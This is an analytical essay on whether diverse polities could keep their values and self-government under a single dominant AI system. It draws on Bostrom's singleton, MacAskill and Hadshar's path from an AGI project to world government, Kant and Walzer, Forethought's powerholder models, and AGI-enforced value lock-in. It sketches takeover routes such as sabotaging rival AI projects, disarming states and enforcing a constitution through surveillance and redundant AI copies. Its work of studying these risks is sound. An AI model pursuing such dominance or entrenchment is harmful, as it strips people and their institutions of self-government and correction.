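# Whether many polities can keep their values under a single dominant AI governance system

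## What a single dominant AI system would be, and what there is to keep

A dominant AI system is an artificial intelligence that, together with whoever directs it, can decide large-scale outcomes against all opposition. No such system exists. Some researchers take the possibility seriously because AI is improving fast and a large enough lead in AI might turn into a lead in everything else. The world's polities, meaning communities that make and enforce their own collective decisions, such as states or autonomous regions, would then live beside a power that none of them could resist. Whether they could still live by different values and rule themselves is a question for political philosophy as much as for computer science. The answer depends on what the system would be like and what people hope to keep.

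Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers use different thresholds for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every intellectual field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and researchers don't yet have a widely accepted method for it.

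### Bostrom's singleton

The general concept is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

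A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government at all. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, it is a singleton. A world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values is also a singleton. The variety of values has gone from such a world, even though nobody has conquered anybody and every polity may still have its own government.

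A dominant AI system is one of several kinds of singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its policies. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It might also deliberately increase diversity if that served its goals.

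The two powers are partly compatible with this picture. Neither concerns language, worship or how people bring up their children, and a singleton need not control everything it can. But a polity inside a singleton keeps its borders and tax base only as long as the singleton allows, since it could reassign both. The power to prevent internal threats also has no clear limit. A community that changes its mind about justice may conclude that the singleton should be removed, and its change of values is then itself a threat. Bostrom's claim covers variety in what people pursue, but not in who may hold supreme power.

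Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of social organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But he notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could work against this trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two routes for the coming decades. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to manage explosive technological change.

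### How the first AGI project could become a world government

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar work out the first of those routes. They argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone having founded one. Their argument, published as work in progress, consists of four claims.

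If alignment is achievable, the project must decide what its AGI should obey. It will probably write this down in a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the AI is to behave. Any such document will have gaps and need amending, and the obvious body to do this work is the project's own governing board. By default, the board would then control both the AGI and the systems that the AGI helps to build. If alignment fails, the AI itself could be in control, with no human directing it. MacAskill and Hadshar treat that as a separate outcome.

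An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The world's research effort rises by less than 5 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. In 2025 they put the yearly growth in computing power used for leading training runs at about 4.5 times. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three. This growth has little effect on the world's total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, the total could grow much faster, at close to AI's own rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

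A large enough intelligence explosion would take the project quickly from AGI to superintelligence and then, unless others stopped it in time, to a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The lead is always relative to the rivals of the time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. MacAskill and Hadshar give examples, which they call speculative, of what a project with superintelligence might do. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, sabotage rival AI projects, and seize the resources of space before anyone else could follow.

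At some point the project would be able to determine what happens next for the whole world. It might then give power back, for instance by releasing its models to everyone, but that would be its own choice, so other polities would have only as much independence as it chose to leave them.

How likely all this is depends on whether the explosion is fast, sustained and concentrated. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a toy model that shows why the shape of growth matters. Let an economy's size at time *t* be e^(tⁿ), and let the leader be a fixed distance *c* further along the same curve. The ratio of leader to follower is then

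R(t) = e^((t+c)ⁿ − tⁿ).

If *n* is 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, the ratio stays at e^c. If *n* is 2 and *c* is 1, the ratio becomes e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. A modest head start becomes dominance even though both sides follow the same path. The model leaves out everything that helps a follower catch up, such as copied methods, chips bought abroad, or stolen AI model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how an AI model behaves). It also assumes that growth keeps accelerating.

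Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that a slower explosion could have the same result, but later added a note saying that the original argument had made a big mistake. For now, the case for that result rests mainly on the explosion being fast.

How concentrated power becomes depends on which part of the economy drives the intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three possibilities. If AI improves only software, the explosion would most likely come first in the United States, and the owners of chips and algorithms would hold power. If AI must also improve chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because their firms are part of the chip supply chain. If growth also needs a larger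 industrial base, China and the Gulf states would become more important and power would spread further.

Other actors could also step in to stop an AI project from becoming a world government. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project has no state above it, but other countries might still obtain its model weights by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips. That threat is weaker if several governments run the project together, because the consortium could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside. Sharing the project among more governments therefore makes outsiders less able to constrain it, so limiting its power depends more on internal checks.

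MacAskill and Hadshar call an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they claim only that present evidence cannot rule out one that is fast, sustained and concentrated. That modest claim seems right. The argument depends most on the step of disarming other powers. A state with a working nuclear deterrent can make its own conquest too dangerous to attempt, however far behind it is in science. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use those years to subdue the Soviet Union, though whether it could have is still disputed. A lead in AI would not be a decisive strategic advantage unless it allowed its holder to neutralise such weapons or win over the people who control them.

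### How things stood in late 2026

Nobody was in that position at the end of 2026, though a few companies, most of them American, held most of the means. The easiest of these to measure is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures are rough because the data miss some owners and compare chips by peak speed rather than by the useful work they do.

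*The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, concludes that no state apart from the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI technology, whatever it spends. That seems to leave other states to choose between forms of managed dependency.

Still, five large competing companies are not a single agency, and the trend could reverse. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes the AI market's structure as unsettled and sketches four futures for it. In one, capable models become so cheap that they resemble generic medicines. In another, each generation of models needs more capital and proprietary data than the last, and only the biggest firms can keep building them. Of these two, only the second resembles the start of MacAskill and Hadshar's story, and even there several firms would have to merge, or one would have to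 defeat the others.

### Values, self-government and culture

"Diversity" covers at least three things, though people who worry about a dominant AI system often speak of it as one. A community's values are the standards by which its members judge what is good, right or worth a sacrifice. Self-government is its ability to make and enforce its own collective decisions. Culture is its shared practices, such as language, ritual, art, cooking and the stories people tell children. The three support one another, but each can survive the loss of the others.

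A small country could lose its self-government without anyone seizing it, by handing its administration to a foreign AI system. Parliament would still sit. Ministers would ask the system to draft the budget, plan the defence forces and settle planning appeals, and they would accept its answers because the answers were good and rejecting them was difficult. After twenty years, no official could do the work unaided. The language might still be thriving, the festivals might be better funded than ever, and most citizens might hold the values their parents held. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this kind of gradual, voluntary transfer under the heading of value erosion. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list technological dependency among the ways concentrated power becomes hard to reverse.

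Polish culture survived without a Polish state. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of the country among themselves in 1795, and no independent Poland returned until 1918. Adam Mickiewicz published *Pan Tadeusz*, which Poles regard as their national epic, in Paris in 1834.

A state can also govern itself while its values come from elsewhere. Protestant missionaries from New England reached the Hawaiian kingdom in 1820. Ten years later Kaʻahumanu, a convert who shared power with the young king, forbade public performances of hula. No foreign government had ordered the ban, but it followed standards that Hawaii's rulers had recently taken from abroad.

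The Hawaiian case is hard to judge because every society gets some of its values from outside, and nobody thinks this is always a loss. The test is whether people could examine the new values and reject them, and AI could make that harder to establish. Stead and Hobbs distinguish political disempowerment, in which an actor overwhelms the institutions that check it, from epistemic and ideological disempowerment, in which an actor shapes what a population knows and believes by controlling the information people receive. A polity could suffer the second kind even if its elections ran perfectly. AI's influence need not be harmful, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its effect on human reasoning to be mixed but probably positive overall.

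### Preserving a way of life, and being able to revise it

A dominant system could also preserve a way of life by preventing it from changing. For example, it could shield a valley of traditional farmers from developers, missionaries, new crops and new ideas, so that they would still sing the same songs a thousand years later. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a range of different societies as insurance against its own mistakes. It would then be preserving them for its own purposes, as a seed bank preserves seeds, and would not have to leave any of them free to change.

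People might do this to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe technology for shaping preferences, with which a religious believer could make it much harder ever to change his or her mind, and could alter the beliefs of his or her children as well. The faith would be safer than any faith has been. The children would have inherited a conclusion without the means to question it. (At the scale of a whole civilisation such an outcome is one form of lock-in, in which the range of values that can hold power in the long run shrinks sharply.)

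Four questions help to tell a community that keeps its values from one that merely displays them:

- Can the polity decide? Its own institutions settle important matters, and the decision takes effect.
- Can it revise? Its members can criticise inherited values and laws, and change them.
- Can it refuse? It can turn down a rule, a service or a technology that the dominant system offers, at a cost it can bear.
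- Can members leave? People who reject the polity's way of life have a real ability to live elsewhere, which political theorists call exit.

The country run by a foreign AI passes the first test only on paper, and fails the third because it can no longer manage without the service. The guarded valley fails the second test. Passing is usually a matter of degree. Luxembourg does not set its own interest rates, but few people would say it has stopped governing itself.

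Revision is the most contestable of the four. A strict religious community may object that openness to change is a liberal value, and that demanding it of everyone imposes one culture on the rest. This objection is strong against a rule that people must keep questioning their beliefs, but weaker against a requirement that they be able to, since a community could meet that requirement without changing a single custom for centuries. The requirement does prevent one generation from settling the matter for all later ones. Some communities want to do exactly that, so the requirement is not neutral between them and their critics.

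Exit protects individuals, while the other three protect the group, which is not always the right unit to protect. In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay, a reader using the name Ebenezer Dukakis observes that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots. A polity may be completely free to decide, revise and refuse while a third of its population detests the result. Leaving helps those people only if somewhere different will admit them. Mickiewicz could publish in Paris because none of the three powers that had divided Poland ruled France. A singleton, by definition, leaves no such place outside its control within reach, and Bostrom counts emigration among the safeguards that would stop working under a bad one. People could then move only between polities inside the singleton, so exit would depend on how different those polities were allowed to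 be.

That points to a difficulty with all four tests. A polity under a dominant AI system might pass them all because the system permits it to, and that permission might last a day or ten thousand years. A long-standing permission may satisfy someone who cares mostly about how people live, but someone who values self-government for its own sake will want to know whether the system could withdraw that permission, and what would happen if it tried.

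## Whether a world authority erodes diversity, and what diversity is worth

In political philosophy, the nearest thing to a dominant AI system is a world state. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how such a state would affect the peoples it ruled, and much of the modern debate goes back to a short passage by Immanuel Kant.

### Kant on universal monarchy

Kant argues in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that independent states with no authority above them are in a condition of war even when no one is fighting, because each judges its own case. Individuals escaped that condition by accepting common laws, and Kant thinks in theory states should do the same and form a world republic. But states refuse, so he settles for a league with no power to coerce its members. He also thinks separate states are better than their fusion under one power that has outgrown the rest, which he calls a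 universal monarchy.

Kant argues that laws lose force as a government extends over more territory, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the beginnings of good and finally collapses into anarchy. Differences of language and religion keep peoples apart. He admits that these differences breed hatred and supply pretexts for war, but he expects the growth of culture to bring peoples closer on matters of principle. The resulting peace would rest on lively competition between them instead of the loss of energy that despotism relies on to keep peace.

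Scholars disagree about what Kant was warning against. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads Kant's "universal monarchy" as an empire in which one strong state has absorbed the others. On this reading, Kant does not object to a federation that states join voluntarily. People who leave a lawless condition gain even from a bad state, but states already have laws, so forcing them into a larger union might destroy good institutions. Forcing them would also override citizens who had made their own laws, even if the union were just. Kleingeld concludes that Kant did not claim that a world federation is more likely to be despotic than its members.

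Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that how a state began does not determine how it governs, and that Kant thought most civil societies began in violence. In a 1793 essay, Kant wrote that universal peace under a single head might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened before in states that grew too large. Fang therefore applies the warning to any world state, even one its members founded freely. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) likewise argues that there are principled reasons to prefer a voluntary league.

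Kant's sentence about the range of government seems to apply to any very large state, which favours Fang's reading. His repeated praise for a world republic is easier to reconcile with Kleingeld's. On either reading, Kant's objection would apply to an AI project that subdued all other states. If every state had agreed to create a dominant AI system, the objection would still apply on Fang's reading, but not on Kleingeld's.

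### Kant's premises if AI could govern any territory

In 1795 orders travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, and a distant governor could ignore them. An AI that ran every district's courts, tax office and police with equal attention would remove that cause of weak laws. Kant's premise about distance would then fail, and so would the last step of his argument, from despotism to anarchy. This makes his conclusion worse, because his universal monarchy eventually falls apart, while a despotism whose laws were as strong at the edges as at the centre might last.

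Fang, who writes about technology in general, accepts that it could solve the problem of governing at scale but doubts that it would solve the problem of public participation. Kant relied on a constitution together with a public that argues openly and makes unjust laws hard for rulers to announce, rather than on the rulers' virtue. People take part partly from love of honour and partly from self-interest, and Fang argues that both motives fade when decisions are made far away and in general terms. Fang cites a review of research on municipalities that found less political participation in larger ones, though extrapolating from towns to a planet is a big step. AI might also help people take part, for example by telling a fisherman how a proposed global rule would affect his catch. Fang would answer that citizens lack the motive more than the means, and that rulers have more reason than citizens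 to exploit new technology.

Kant also thought that the danger of war restrained despots. He reasoned that a state needs wealth to be powerful, and that people produce wealth only if they have some freedom. A world state would have no rivals to fear, so it would lack this restraint. AI could also weaken the link between wealth and freedom, since a ruler whose machines produced the wealth would lose little by restricting people.

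Another of Kant's safeguards depends on delegation. A monarch must govern through officials, who need public rules to guide them. Fang explains that even rules serving only the monarch give the law a fixed form from which reform can begin. An AI that carried out its director's wishes case by case would need no published rules, and there might be no official in a position to refuse. AI would thus remove both the weakness Kant expected in a world government and some of the checks he hoped would restrain any government.

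### The tyranny argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the "tyranny argument" to Kant. According to this argument, a world government might become an inescapable tyranny with the power to make humanity serve its interests, and opposition to it might cause endless civil wars. The political philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by regional revolts.

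In *The Universal Republic*, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi (2024) objects that these are predictions about politics that the people making them rarely test. He modelled how long democracy lasts in a country using lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the most informative variables. The data covered most of the world's countries over 120 years and included geographical, economic, cultural and social features. He then applied the model to an imaginary state with the features of the whole world, including its inequality and its many languages and religions. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he reports that such a state would have a rather high chance of remaining democratic, similar to the average for countries that had been democratic at some point since 1900.

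This result counts against the claim that a state as diverse and unequal as the world is bound to become a tyranny. It is less informative about a dominant AI system. Every country in the data had neighbours, so the simulation cannot show what happens to a democracy with no outside competitors, the condition that worried Kant. Every government in the data also needed human soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. The simulated state also starts out as a democracy. Koenig-Archibugi rules out unification by force because the world has nine nuclear powers and 27 million active military and paramilitary personnel, but a decisive strategic advantage would mean being able to overcome those forces. Finally, the simulation measures whether democracy survives, and a democratic world state could last for centuries while its cultures grew more alike.

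### The homogeneity argument

Michael Walzer (1999) argues in *International Society* that, to last, a global state would have to win its citizens' loyalty and express a political culture of its own, as states do today. He doesn't see how it could then accommodate anything like the present range of cultures and religions. Some communities can pass on their way of life only if they live partly apart, and central rule over the whole world leaves too little room for that. He thinks the despotism Kant feared threatens groups more than individuals.

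Walzer thinks even a world federation would make its members more alike. A single code of rights would apply everywhere, and citizens who felt oppressed would appeal to global courts. Pressure from the centre would make undemocratic states democratic. Walzer favours democracy, but he wants communities to reach it through their own politics, which must be able to produce other results. He also expects that only groups already sovereign when the federation began would have a secure place in it. A minority in the United States that fails to win its case there can appeal to an international body, or its members can emigrate, but citizens of a global union would have neither option.

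Empires have often treated minorities better. The Ottoman millet system, for example, gave religious communities partial legal autonomy. Walzer calls arrangements of this sort "the most stable regime of toleration known in world history". But the central government grants such autonomy and can always cancel it, and empires do little to protect individuals.

Walzer's premise about loyalty may not hold for a dominant AI system. A state promotes a common culture partly because it needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and accept the result when they lose an election. A system that could collect resources and keep order without anyone's goodwill would have less need of a shared identity. It could tolerate very strange communities, as the Ottomans did, and perhaps stranger ones. For the same reason, those communities would have no cooperation to withhold if the system changed its policy.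 AI thus weakens the argument that central rule requires sameness, and strengthens Walzer's point that autonomy under an empire is insecure. (Cultures may also converge with nobody requiring it, simply because everyone uses the same AI.)

Defenders of world government reply that Walzer has the wrong kind of state in mind. Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic is federal. National and local governments would make most decisions, and the constitution would reserve some powers for them that the centre could not take back on its own. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state would have to bring organised violence under common control, but could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. The theorist Nancy Kokaz goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and suggests that only a global state may be strong enough to protect local communities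 from global capitalism, which already wears them down. A world authority could perhaps protect a polity of 50,000 people from a worldwide entertainment market that the polity can do little about alone.

These replies show that a world authority need not make everyone alike, but not what would stop it from doing so. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who favours a world state, argues that somebody must have the final say on which level of government handles a question, and that this has to be the centre. If he is right, a federal division of powers is safe only while the centre respects it. In existing federations, member governments have their own officials, voters and police, and sometimes militias, all of which make it harder for the centre to ignore the constitution. Member governments might have no such leverage over a dominant AI system.

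### Reasons to value diversity

How bad it would be for a world authority to make people more alike depends on why diversity matters. If diversity has intrinsic value, something valuable is lost when a way of life disappears, even if all its former members are happy with what replaced it. If it has instrumental value, the harm depends on which of its benefits are lost.

Walzer appeals to both kinds of reason. He treats cultural difference as an important value and also argues that peace, equality and liberty are better pursued by many agents in many places. A failure in one place can then prompt action in another, and communities can copy or revise each other's successes. W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz similarly argues in Interpretation (2018), a journal of political philosophy, that having many states supports diversity of character and culture and sustains human progress. He takes as his motto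 Machiavelli's remark that more states produce more able men.

A thousand communities, each shielded from change like the valley of traditional farmers, might satisfy someone who values diversity only for its own sake. They would be nearly useless to someone who values it as a source of discoveries, because communities discover things by trying them, sometimes failing, and borrowing from one another. This instrumental case for diversity would weaken if a superintelligence could predict how a new form of marriage or property would turn out, since the world would have less need of communities willing to try it. The intrinsic case would be unaffected, but it faces the objection that more variety is not always better, since a new form of slavery would also add variety. Walzer himself wants a minimum of human rights enforced everywhere.

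Many people defend a way of life because it is their own, not because it adds to the world's diversity. Poles under the partitions, for example, wanted the Polish language to survive mainly for this reason. They claimed the right to run their own lives, and that claim would hold even if diversity had no value in general.

### Moral trade and the number of powerholders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* quantifies part of the instrumental case for diversity. It defines powerholders as the people who collectively shape the future after an intelligence explosion, and estimates that about 10,000 to 1,000,000 of them would give the best chance of a nearly ideal outcome, provided that they differ from one another as much as two living people picked at random.

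Some of the benefit comes from moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Suppose Ana thinks eating meat is a grave wrong and cares a little about poverty, while Ben has the opposite priorities. Ana gives money to an anti-poverty charity Ben supports, and in return Ben stops eating meat. Both think the world has improved, though neither has persuaded the other. The exchange works because Ana can't force Ben to stop eating meat. A polity that held its land and laws only by a dominant system's permission would have little to offer that system in trade.

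Forethought's first model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing societies. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the most common, want a pleasant life for humanity in the Milky Way and care little about anything further off. When the resources of space are auctioned, the easygoers bid for the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant remainder, which is nearly everything. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of that remainder, *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

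Let *p* be the chance that a powerholder is a bodhisattva, *q* the chance that he or she is a rival, and *N* the number of powerholders. If nobody of either type is present, the value is zero. Otherwise the bodhisattvas can expect a share of *p*/(*p* + *q*), so the expected value is

V(N) = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

If *p* and *q* are both 1 in 10,000, the expected outcome is about 9 per cent of the maximum with 1,000 powerholders, 43 per cent with 10,000, and almost 50 per cent with 100,000. Adding people up to that point helps because each one might be a bodhisattva. After that, adding more people brings in bodhisattvas and rivals at the same rate, and the expected share stays at one half.

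Diversity also brings a danger. Among many powerholders there may be a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin the future for everyone, perhaps by starting a wasteful race to grab resources in space or by threatening a catastrophe to extort concessions. If one destroyer is enough to reduce the value to zero, and *d* is the chance that a powerholder is one, the formula becomes

V(N) = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − d − p − q)ᴺ].

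With *p* and *q* still at 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Destroyer rate | 1,000 powerholders | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 43% | 50% | 50% | No upper limit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 43% | 45% | 18% | About 26,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 39% | 18% | 0% | About 15,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 16% | 0% | 0% | About 5,500 |

Forethought does not know the destroyer rate, so it makes what it calls a wild guess, spreading the rate evenly over the powers of ten between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. On that guess, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. Forethought gives this danger less weight than the benefits because it thinks a single person is unlikely to have such power. The other powerholders would probably see the threat coming and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

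### Shared goods and better reflection

The first model has little use for diversity if rivals are common. If 1 powerholder in 10 is a rival and 1 in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected value never rises above about 0.1 per cent. Forethought's second model deals with this case. Each person has a private project and also cares slightly about some good that everyone values, which Forethought calls a moral public good. Person *i* has the utility

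uᵢ = xᵢ + m × y,

where *xᵢ* is spending on that person's own project, *y* is total spending on the shared good, and *m* is how much a unit of the shared good matters compared with a unit of the private one. If *m* is 1/1,000, nobody will fund the shared good alone, since it would mean giving up one unit of value for a thousandth of a unit. But if *N* people agree to contribute one unit each, every one of them gives up 1 and receives *m* × *N*. The deal is worth making only if N ≥ 1/m, which here means at least 1,000 people.

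Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. On that assumption, 1,000 powerholders are enough for half of the possible shared goods, and a million are enough for all of them. The model requires a way to make and enforce very large agreements, through a government or voluntary deals. Smaller groups can also make their own deals. Suppose there are ten people, five from each of two nations, who value national glory at 80 per cent of their private projects and a universal good at 11 per cent. A deal among all ten for the universal good is worth 1.1 times as much to each person as private projects, but a deal among five compatriots for national glory is worth 4 times as much. Strong polities could therefore draw resources away from universal goods.

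Powerholders might also improve one another's values by arguing. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers and from AI systems that agree with him, and Forethought expects 10 to 100 powerholders to be enough for most of the benefit of honest disagreement. Having more powerholders would also make it more likely that someone champions a rare view containing an insight everyone else has missed. That benefit continues up to about 10,000 powerholders. With that many, someone would probably be willing to have AI work out the best version of every known system of values, so rare views would no longer need their own champions.

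### How far the numbers can be trusted

Forethought acknowledges that the rates are guesses. Its estimate for bodhisattvas multiplies three uncertain fractions: people with a strong enough commitment to doing good (0.1 to 50 per cent), those among them who reflect in the right way (10 to 50 per cent), and those who also begin with the right intuitions (1 to 100 per cent). The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. The upper figure of 1,000,000 powerholders mostly reflects the lowest rates Forethought considered for bodhisattvas and for *m*. If bodhisattvas were as common as 1 in 4, a few dozen powerholders would be enough.

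The benefit is much smaller when powerholders have similar views. Suppose 10,000 powerholders belong to 100 blocs, and everyone in a bloc has the same values. In the first model they count as 100 people, and the expected value falls from 43 per cent to about 1 per cent. Forethought considers this a serious limitation, particularly for small groups, because people who seize power together tend to know and resemble one another.

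Forethought also assumes that value is linear, so twice the resources produce twice the good. An even chance of everything or nothing is then as good as a guaranteed half. If value grew only with the square root of resources, the guaranteed half would be worth 71 per cent of the maximum and the gamble 50 per cent. Larger numbers make the outcome more predictable, so they would still help beyond the point where the linear model shows no further gain. Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. Its models also leave out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in power. For these reasons, its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest.

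Even a million powerholders would be only about 1 in 8,000 of the people now alive. Everyone else could be powerless without lowering the score. So could most of the powerholders, because the easygoers' happy societies have almost no value in the first model. Diversity matters in that model as a way of finding the few people with the right values. The model leaves out most of what matters to anyone who doubts that there is a single correct set of values, or who thinks that communities have a claim to govern themselves whatever their values are.

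The models' results also depend on the number of powerholders, not the number of polities. A single world state in which a million people held equal shares of power would score as well as a million independent polities. If each of today's roughly 200 states acted as one powerholder, the first model would give them an expected value of about 2 per cent. Forethought's results therefore support spreading power among many people, and especially preventing a small group from seizing it with the help of AI, but they don't directly support keeping polities independent.

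The argument depends mostly on the assumption that powerholders differ as much as two random people do. People today differ partly because they grew up under different governments and with different languages and religions. If Walzer is right that a world authority would gradually wear down those differences, a million powerholders born a few generations later might be no more diverse than a far smaller group today.

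## Lock-in: how one set of values could become permanent

Past empires all broke up or changed, and many of the peoples they ruled went back to their own languages and laws. Peoples under a dominant AI system might never be able to do that. Some researchers think AI could hold one set of values in place for millions of years.

### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. In global value lock-in, powerful actors could have ended up with many different values beforehand, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside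 it.

This kind of lock-in doesn't have to make the world uniform. If many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, and nobody could ever coordinate them again, that would lock in disunity. Global value lock-in also concerns only actors with power, so a mountain village could keep its own religion for a million years afterwards, provided it never had any influence over large-scale decisions.

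MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) he prefers the title's term to "lock-in". An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise and its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. MacAskill looks for such events that also predictably change how good the future will be. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the cases that worry him most, rulers could change society at any time and never do. The word also fits badly when society keeps changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still matter for ever.

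His first point affects the test of whether a polity can revise its values. If a polity's rulers are free to change its laws but have made sure that neither they nor their successors will ever want to, the polity passes that test only formally.

### An AGI-enforced constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out how a world government with access to AGI might make its constitution last indefinitely, and MacAskill condensed their argument into a short procedure.

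The government first needs a record of what the constitution means. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could question the founders about thousands of hard cases and keep everything it learned. If scientists had worked out how to run a human mind as software, the government could store the founders' minds as well.

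It then has to align an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the task, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant government could also ban rival systems, so its own AI wouldn't have to keep up with them and it could use slow, expensive alignment methods.

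Next, the government gives the AGI power. The AGI might run the state itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. The government stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so no local disaster can destroy them all.

Finally, it checks the AI systems that do the daily work, because they learn on the job and learning might change their goals. From time to time it reloads the original AGI, which has learned nothing since, and has it examine the working systems and any proposed successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. (Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.)

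Enforcing one set of values might become affordable even if it required watching everyone around the clock. According to Finnveden and colleagues, hardware with at least the processing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Using that much hardware to monitor each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the bill would drop to about $19 trillion after twenty years, and an economy with AGI might be far larger than today's. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

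They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They are more confident about storing values and fending off outsiders than about keeping an AI's motives fixed. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to.

### Why copies help, and when they don't

Redundancy is what makes such long periods plausible. Suppose an AI judge gives the wrong ruling 1 per cent of the time. If five copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err, which has a probability of

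10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 rulings. With eleven copies it is about once in 2 billion. Each extra copy adds a fixed cost and cuts the error rate by a large factor, so a rich institution could make random errors as rare as it liked.

It is reasonable to assume that stray faults in computer memory are independent, but not that errors of judgement are, because five copies of the same AI may all be misled by the same bad argument. If a tenth of each copy's errors came from causes that misled every copy at once, the majority would be wrong about once in 1,000 rulings, a hundred times as often as if all the errors were independent. Adding more copies would hardly help, and if the copies shared all their errors, a majority of five would be wrong as often as a single copy.

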